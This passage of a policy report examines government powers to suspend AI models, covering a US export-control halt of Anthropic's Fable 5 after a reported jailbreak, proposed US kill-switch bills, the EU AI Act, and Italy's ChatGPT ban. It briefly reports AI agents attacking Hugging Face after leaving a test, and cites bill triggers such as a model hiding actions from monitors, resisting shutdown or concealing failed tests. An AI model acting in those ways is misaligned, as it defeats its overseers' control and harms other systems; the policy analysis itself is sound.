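A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs developers who are Canadian citizens and work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export-control law. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint also relied on the main US sanctions statute, which exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion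 argued that Fable 5 and its answers are also informational materials.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it had lost the newest tool at the centre of its development work, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. This was the plaintiff's own account of losing a tool that had launched three days earlier and had an older substitute. No judge tested the claim. Legion voluntarily dropped the suit after Lutnick lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July.

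So no court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Ten days after Sawicki's report, S&P Global quoted Kessler as telling Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Another developer that received such a letter would have to argue the order's legality from scratch while its model was offline.

### What programmers lost

The suspension was also a natural experiment. All customers lost access to the model at the same time, for reasons unrelated to how any of them used it, and then regained it. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension to test how much a stronger model helps programmers.

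Hua studied public pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting the change. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped, so she could identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order. She compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, over four phases: before Fable 5 launched, the three days it was available, its suspension, and the two weeks after it returned.

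Her method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over the same period. If merging became less common for everyone in late June, perhaps because of holidays, the control group would show it, and Hua could subtract that change. Her statistical model also adjusts for lasting differences between individual developers. The main estimate is:

effect of access = (β1 + β3) / 2

Here β1 is the difference in the share of pull requests merged within seven days between the three days when the model was available and the suspension, for Fable 5 users relative to the control group. β3 is the same difference for the two weeks after the model returned.

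Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or a slight loss. The group didn't visibly slow down during the suspension. Its members opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, although Hua had no reliable control group for that count.

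These results don't establish that the halt did programmers no harm. About 93% of the group's pull requests were already merged within a week before Fable 5 existed, so there was little room for improvement. The share merged within an hour started at around 74%, so it had more room to improve. It didn't change, but the interval for the change runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves. A merge therefore mostly shows that a developer was satisfied, not that the code was good or quick to write. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in a way Hua could use.

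One of her checks also shows how noisy the comparison is. Fable 5 was unavailable both before its launch and during the suspension, so the gap between the two groups should have been about the same in both periods. She estimated that the gap changed by −2.6 points, which is larger than the effect she was trying to measure, though the interval (−6.2 to +1.1) includes zero.

The study is still far better evidence than the predictions of disruption, but it is most informative about a brief halt with a good fallback. Among the group's pull requests with a Claude label, 82.3% listed Fable 5 while it was first available. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. Users also had only three days to build around the new model before it was suspended.

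After the model returned, only 26.9% of the group's labelled pull requests named it. Some people may have found they didn't need it, or no longer trusted it to stay available. Price could also explain part of the drop, because Anthropic capped how much of a subscription customers could spend on Fable 5 until 7 July and sold access through usage credits after that.

### Cyber defenders, Europe and Chinese models

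Hua's study does not cover security teams, which may have lost more. Mythos 5's users had been given access specifically to find weaknesses before attackers did, and they lost that access for two weeks. More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that they deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Their argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the vulnerabilities that went unfixed.

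Some of those defenders were abroad. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. It said that it was assessing what the order meant for European citizens, and that the models offered benefits for cyberdefence but also raised serious security concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it took the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it to strengthen their defences. The think tank CEPA later wrote that the order had angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors gain ground.

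The gain for Chinese models is difficult to attribute to the order. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in the same weeks and would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed online. A rise in Chinese models' share of use in late June could therefore reflect either event or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know whether former Fable 5 users switched to GLM-5.2 more often than similar people who had never used Fable 5. Hua's data can't show this because the model labels come from Claude Code, which doesn't record people who moved to another company's tool.

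There is better evidence that competitors saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Advertisements show what companies think will sell, but they don't measure how many customers left. If many did leave for open-weight models, a later order against an American developer would affect fewer users.

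Other American developers felt the effects too. On 26 June, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government, which had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

### How much risk the order removed

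The order probably removed very little of the risk from the jailbreak that Amazon reported. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. The order covered none of these models, so an attacker who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could have got the same help from another model that evening. In the earlier formula, d was close to 1, so the order prevented almost no expected harm, however dangerous the technique was.

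Anthropic ran those tests and had good reason to want that result, but the security experts who wrote to the government made the same point about other models. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi also quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and turning the model's output into working test scripts took several manual steps. She concluded that this should never have led to an export control.

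The harder case is that the jailbreak might have led to something worse. Anthropic says the underlying model can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other. If Amazon's technique, or a variation on it, had unlocked those abilities for the public, attackers would have had no equivalent substitute. In that case d would have been low and H very large. Officials who had just learned of the jailbreak on 12 June couldn't be sure how far it went, so stopping the model while they found out was a defensible precaution. By Anthropic's account, two weeks of joint review found no such danger. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

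A narrower halt might have given officials much of the same protection. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. During the review, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request that looked related to computer security there and left Fable 5 available for everything else. Some dangerous requests could still have got through, because a jailbreak works by disguising what a request is for. But most users would have kept access to Fable 5, and the government could have ordered a complete shutdown only if a wider jailbreak was discovered. The order ruled out this approach because it restricted access by nationality, so a foreigner needed a licence even for a harmless question.

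Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the same underlying abilities. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic hasn't said how many. If Anthropic is right that the technique only gave access to ordinary defensive work, the classifier mainly inconveniences programmers fixing their own code, while an attacker can still make the same request to an older model.

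## Laws that let a regulator suspend or withdraw a model

US officials stopped Fable 5 with an export law because they had no law written for stopping a dangerous model. The European Union has such a law, and its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce it since August 2026. In the United States, members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have proposed similar powers, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

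### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, or withdraw or recall it. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems in general, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also reaches people who already have the product. Neither would reach the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

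A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also ask for measures that reduce a risk while the model stays available, but only after it has evaluated the model and has "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such test for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. EU law requires authorities to act proportionately, so the Commission could hardly withdraw a model over late paperwork. But no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage has to be at stake before it can order a withdrawal.

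Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk commits to dealing with the danger, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, though in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The Commission doesn't need a court's approval. A provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

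The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model under Article 93. It has had the power for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission's dialogues with developers can also stay private, so the threat of withdrawal may already have changed a company's plans without outsiders noticing.

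A European withdrawal would be easier to obey than the Fable 5 order, because it would depend on where the developer supplies the model and not on each user's citizenship. It would also leave the model running everywhere else.

### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American texts. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, provided the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the means to switch their models off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to switch the models off. Anadolu Agency points out that the department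 would get no switch of its own, so the developer would carry out the shutdown.

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but no federal agency could suspend one on its own. Under this law, Commerce probably could not have stopped Fable 5 by letter. Anthropic stands to gain from such a rule. It says the draft puts into practice its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, the same month as the Fable 5 order.

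Two more proposals came out in November. On the 18th, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also calls for independent testing and for companies to develop verified shutdown protocols. The state would use its power when a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is a partial shift for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

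The next day, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with civil penalties for violations. The announcement does not define the threshold for that danger, and the sponsors are still seeking advice on the bill's text.

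None of the federal proposals is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse with it unless both chambers pass it first. Senate Democrats, who take the majority in January, promise comprehensive AI legislation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters interpreted as a sign he wouldn't sign new AI rules in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

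California may move sooner. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged quick legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But an emergency shutdown power is a demanding measure, and the think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, that the most demanding bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law.

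The table compares the European law with the proposals whose procedures are known in some detail. The details about California come from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Measure is necessary and appropriate | An incident has occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
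| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Role of courts | Review afterwards | Review afterwards | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards; developer can seek an injunction |
| Lesser measures | Dialogue, binding commitments, risk reduction | Slowing the model, disabling a capability, suspending accounts | None reported | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |

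### Past harm and imminent harm

The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act and the AEGIS draft measure different things, although the Act's look like lower versions of those in AEGIS. Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Under AEGIS, a judge would need to see a foreseeable and imminent risk, which can exist before anyone gets hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

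Suppose researchers testing a widely used model find a jailbreak that makes it plan and carry out attacks on hospital computers, and nobody else has used the jailbreak yet. Homeland Security could do nothing under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill excludes behaviour in structured tests and nothing has happened outside them. Under AEGIS, Commerce could go to court as soon as it had evidence that attacks causing more than $1 billion in damage were imminent.

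On Thursday, a criminal gang uses the jailbreak to attack several hospitals, killing 12 patients, seriously injuring 30, and causing $150 million in damage. Homeland Security can now order the model offline that evening, assuming the attack counts as conduct that the developer did not intend. Commerce still has to rely on predicted harm, because the 42 dead and injured are fewer than AEGIS requires. If the gang is moving on to other hospitals, Commerce can argue that the next attacks will exceed the threshold.

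On Friday, police arrest the gang and the developer blocks the jailbreak. A judge applying AEGIS would probably refuse to suspend the model, since no imminent risk remains. Homeland Security could still order a shutdown because the incident has occurred, but the order would have to be proportionate. In this case, the bill with the lower figures becomes usable later and stays usable longer.

Some of the Kill Switch Act's other triggers require no harm. They include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. Read literally, they could cover a coding assistant that conceals a failed test from the program checking its work. The secretary would then have wide discretion over which of many minor incidents to act on.

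Yet the bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Anadolu Agency notes that the incident began in a test, and the bill mostly excludes tests, though lawyers could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment by the time of the attack. The main model was also an unreleased prototype, and the bill defines the companies it covers by the systems they offer to others. This leaves a serious gap for internal deployments, where a developer may run its most capable model first.

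AEGIS sets a very high bar. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading laboratories caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The power could still have been useful, since its trigger is the risk of such harm, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that something unprecedented was about to happen.

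The public accounts of AEGIS also don't specify how likely the harm must be. Judges might disagree about whether a 5% chance of a $2 billion attack, an expected loss of $100 million, is a risk of more than $1 billion or only a remote possibility. The thresholds in both bills cover the size of the harm but not displacement, so officials could meet every condition for shutting down a model that attackers can easily replace.

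AEGIS relies on independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but AEGIS would allow developers to pay them. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluation group METR told California's senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Under that bill, a new Commerce official would license and oversee the evaluators, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. CNA's account of AEGIS mentions only registration.

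### Fines and the end of an order

A developer that defied an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company earning $500 million a year from its models would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine out of what it earned by keeping the model running. The EU's maximum fine for that company would be $1.5 billion, or 75 days of the American fine. Homeland Security would also have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so the threat might not make a large developer comply quickly. The bill would also let the department ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would be harder to ignore.

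Under the bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill has no rule for ending an order once the danger is over. A developer that fixed the flaw on day 70 would have missed both deadlines and would have to rely on the secretary choosing to lift the order.

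Article 93 also has no rule for lifting an order. California's recommendations would require the state to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, and would have its Office of Emergency Services investigate every order and update its safety guidance. Without a rule for lifting orders, a company may have to negotiate an end to one, as Anthropic did in June, and officials can ask for concessions unrelated to the original danger.

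### California's suspension of Cruise

Regulators have suspended deployed AI before, though not general-purpose models. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, with immediate effect and without going to court. In August, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. Under the suspension, Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver on board.

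The DMV said it ordered the suspension because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it got the full footage only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging. An AI regulator would similarly depend on the developer for information, since the developer holds the logs.

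The suspension was effective even where California has no authority. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, including in Texas and Arizona. It recalled 950 cars to update their software, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited costs and competition, so the suspension may only have hastened that decision.

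The displacement of riders to other services did little harm in this case. The danger came from Cruise's software and its dealings with the regulator, so riders who switched to Cruise's rival Waymo avoided that danger. Waymo kept its own permits and was providing 100,000 paid rides a week across its cities by August 2024.

The DMV also had an advantage that American AI regulators lack, because Cruise needed a permit to operate and the department only had to withdraw it. Developers need no licence to release a model in the United States, so a regulator would have to justify interrupting a lawful business.

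### The order against Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid's case shows how slowly an ordinary enforcement action can move. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow customers, search them or tell them to leave. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

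In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. If it used such a system after the ban, it would have to monitor the risks and stop using the system if it could not control them.

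However, Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, the year a press investigation exposed it. The FTC's order stopped Rite Aid from bringing the system back and warned other retailers, but it came more than three years later, too late to protect the customers staff had wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired.

The FTC ordered the models deleted, which suits a case where investigators have finished their work. The Kill Switch Act would instead require a developer to preserve the weights after an emergency order, when the alarm may still prove false.

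### Objections to a shutdown power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that companies will meet the government's minimum standard and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". This can happen, but the bill's minimum is mainly the ability to switch a model off, and OpenAI's slow search for copies in July suggests that companies were not competing to exceed it. Homeland Security would also have to update its requirements every year.

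Thierer's argument is stronger against fixed thresholds. If the government seems to take an interest only at ten deaths, a developer might treat anything below that as tolerable. But other laws still apply below the threshold. In November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

He also warns that a government could abuse the power and threaten free speech, especially with a technology that people use to communicate. Reason notes that similar fears helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. An administration that disliked a chatbot's political answers could look for a hidden action or an unintended goal and cite that as its reason for using the power.

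The best reply to critics of such laws is that the government has already stopped a model without one, and did so without stating its reasons in the order or going before a judge. The advocacy group ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a deployment. The Kill Switch Act would provide part of one by requiring the secretary to report the grounds for each order to Congress. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so officials could still choose whichever route had fewer safeguards. AEGIS would go further by barring other agencies from suspending a model.

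Thierer adds that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so a shutdown would handicap American companies while users and attackers moved elsewhere. This is a good reason to ask what substitutes exist before ordering a shutdown, but a weaker argument against having the power to order one. If a model has escaped its developer's control and is damaging other companies' systems, stopping it is useful even if an equally capable Chinese model exists.

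Critics of prior court approval worry about delay. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, and in urgent cases before hearing the other side, but Commerce would first need evidence that a judge without technical training could follow. Suppose officials request ten shutdowns, three of which are false alarms that would cost $60 million each, and the judge rejects those three. Court approval then saves $180 million. If it also delays the seven justified shutdowns by two days each, and each danger costs $10 million a day, the delay costs $140 million and approval is still worthwhile. At $20 million a day, the delay costs $280 million, and officials should act before seeking approval.

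California's panel chose to let officials issue orders that take effect at once, which the developer could then ask a judge to suspend. The developer would have the strongest reason to get to court quickly and the best evidence about what its model can do. Even an immediate order would be too slow for a break-in as fast as the one in July, when only the developer's own monitoring could help.

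## Blocking an AI service in one country

A country that cannot shut down a foreign company's AI model can still try to keep its residents from using it. Italy did this with ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and economists have probably studied that ban more closely than any other forced halt of an AI service.

### How to block a service, and how users get around it

The company that offers the service can block it in one country by refusing connections from that country's IP addresses. This is quick and doesn't affect service in other countries, but the company has to cooperate.

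Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country. New users there can no longer download it, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working, and so does the service's website.

If the company refuses to cooperate, a government can turn to network operators. Their simplest method uses the domain name system, the directory that translates web addresses into server numbers. The operator's directory stops giving out the right number, but users can get around this by choosing another directory in their settings. Operators can also refuse to carry traffic to the server's number. This is harder to get around, but it can cut off unrelated websites because many services share cloud servers. Both methods are much milder than shutting down the whole internet. Neither affects the servers themselves, which police would have to seize to shut down.

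A virtual private network (VPN) defeats most of these blocks. It sends a user's encrypted traffic to a server in another country, which passes it on. The network operator sees only a connection to the VPN, and the AI company sees what looks like a visitor from abroad. Most casual users won't use one, but people with a strong reason to use the service will, and they may include the ones the government most wants to stop. In a hypothetical case where 5% of ordinary users and 80% of fraudsters switch to a VPN, the block ends 95% of the harmless use and 20% of the fraud.

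Users can also switch to another copy of the model. Blocking one company's chatbot doesn't affect the same model inside another company's product or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Even a perfect block would only stop use inside the country. If criminals abroad are using a model to attack Italian hospitals, blocking the service in Italy would not stop them.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

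In March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante had taken similar action against the companion app Replika in February.

Italy's data protection authority gave four reasons for its order in *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023). It said that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. It also said that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover,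 and Italian law also provides for up to two years in prison.

The Garante directed its order at OpenAI rather than at network operators, and on 31 March the Associated Press (2023) reported that it was unclear how Italy would block ChatGPT nationwide. That day, OpenAI began refusing connections from Italian IP addresses. It also told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

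On 12 April, the Garante set out its conditions for ChatGPT's return in the press release *ChatGPT* (2023). By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain its data processing to people before they signed up and ask Italian users to declare that they were adults. It had to use consent or "legitimate interest", rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people object to that use and have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce proper age verification.

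OpenAI restored access in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, after adding an age check and a way to object to training. It announced the new privacy rights for users across Europe. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany added to the pressure by announcing their own investigations during April, but OpenAI's changes followed the Garante's list so closely that the Italian order probably explains most of them.

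It is less clear that the harm fell. The first age check relied on what users typed in, and none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model without the data it had already collected. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the ban flawed because regulators failed to recognise how generative AI differs from other technology. The criticism is fair on accuracy. Nobody can look up a false statement inside a language model and correct it as they would in a database, and erasing one person's data from a trained model is not much easier.

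### The effect on Italian programmers

Like the suspension of Fable 5, the ban was a natural experiment. Because it applied only to Italy, economists could compare Italian programmers with similar ones elsewhere. Three papers made this comparison using public GitHub records, and their results conflict.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, which are versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, around half the average of about 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days, and users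 who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The 50% figure applies only to a rare event, not to everyone's work. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had lost time getting around the ban. They estimated what would have happened in Italy without it by combining data from other EU countries. Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index of search interest on the first working day after the ban, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Italians also made more use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. The number who connected through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by almost 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not tell how many people got back into ChatGPT.

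A year later, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this analysis with one that covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared four working days before the ban with four during it, mainly measuring whether a user did any productive work on a given day. This time they found no significant effect on overall output.

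Less experienced users, who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of being active on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the evidence remained strong for the increase in accepted changes but was weak for the increase in activity. Experienced users produced about as much as before but became less likely to close issues (bug reports and other open tasks).

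Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they struggled to spot. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Their explanation is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but it is a poor guide to what beginners would lose if a government blocked a model from 2026.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a longer-lasting loss. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italians' output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4%. The average Italian user recorded about six of these actions a week, so the loss was less than half an action a week. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir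 and Raschky found.

Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT's return with a 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, which covers code reviews, bug reports and discussions. However, their model compares the weeks after the ban ended with the weeks before it began. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone can't easily explain a difference between them.

The three papers probably disagree largely because they cover different lengths of time. A comparison over a few days captures people's surprise and their search for a workaround, while one over four weeks can also capture projects they started late or never started. The papers also use different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper still counts a programmer as active if they made two changes in a day instead of ten, although counting every action gave broadly similar results.

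None of the papers could observe who had used ChatGPT, so their estimates average over people who lost the tool and people who had never used it. If a third of Italian programmers used it, an average loss of 6.4% would mean that users lost about 19%. Many also had a substitute, because GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Google's Bard, which Kreitmeir and Raschky list as another alternative, did not launch in the EU until July.

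### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors seem to have taken the ban much more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. They treated firms in information and professional services as highly exposed because chatbots can help with more of their tasks. Over the four weeks of the ban, highly exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7%, after adjusting for the stock returns of less exposed Italian firms and the matched firms abroad. Small firms and young firms did about 7% worse than large and old ones. The Italian market overall showed no significant reaction.

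A month without ChatGPT cannot have destroyed that much value by itself. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all of its profit for a month reduces its value by less than 0.6%. Investors may instead have expected years of strict AI regulation in Italy, which would fit the lack of a notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Unrelated news could also explain the result. Bertomeu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, so a bad month at a few of them could account for much of it. They did find that exposed firms hadn't fallen more than others when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in 2022.

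The results for share prices and programmers don't necessarily conflict. GitHub records show what people did during the ban, while a share price reflects what investors expect over many years. Staff at listed firms may also have found the ban harder to get around, since company networks often restrict VPNs. Many programmers who contribute to public projects work independently or for small firms.

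The journal version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on financial analysts and leaves share prices out of the abstract. It found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The forecasts also became less accurate. This evidence is more convincing than the fall in share prices, because any news about a company would have reached both groups.

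### DeepSeek refuses Italian jurisdiction

The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether the company stored the data in China. In the press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante says DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

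The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). CPO Magazine reports that DeepSeek appears to have withdrawn it voluntarily after receiving the Garante's questions. The inquiry may therefore have led to the removal, but the order came too late to have caused it.

DeepSeek's website remained available, as Opanasenko reported in *Italy blocks Chinese chatbot DeepSeek*, so Italians could keep sending the company their data. Removing the app presumably meant fewer new users, but nobody seems to have measured how many fewer. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the measure as in force with no end date, which suggests that DeepSeek never satisfied the Garante. OpenAI accepted European law and had European customers to win back, but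 a company that denies being subject to that law has little reason to negotiate. The Garante would have needed network operators to block DeepSeek's website.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. This helps privacy, because someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer sends no data to China. If the Garante had instead been worried about what the model could help people do, the block would have failed, because people could still run those copies.

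### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People had used it to produce sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent, as Berry (2026) reports in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*.

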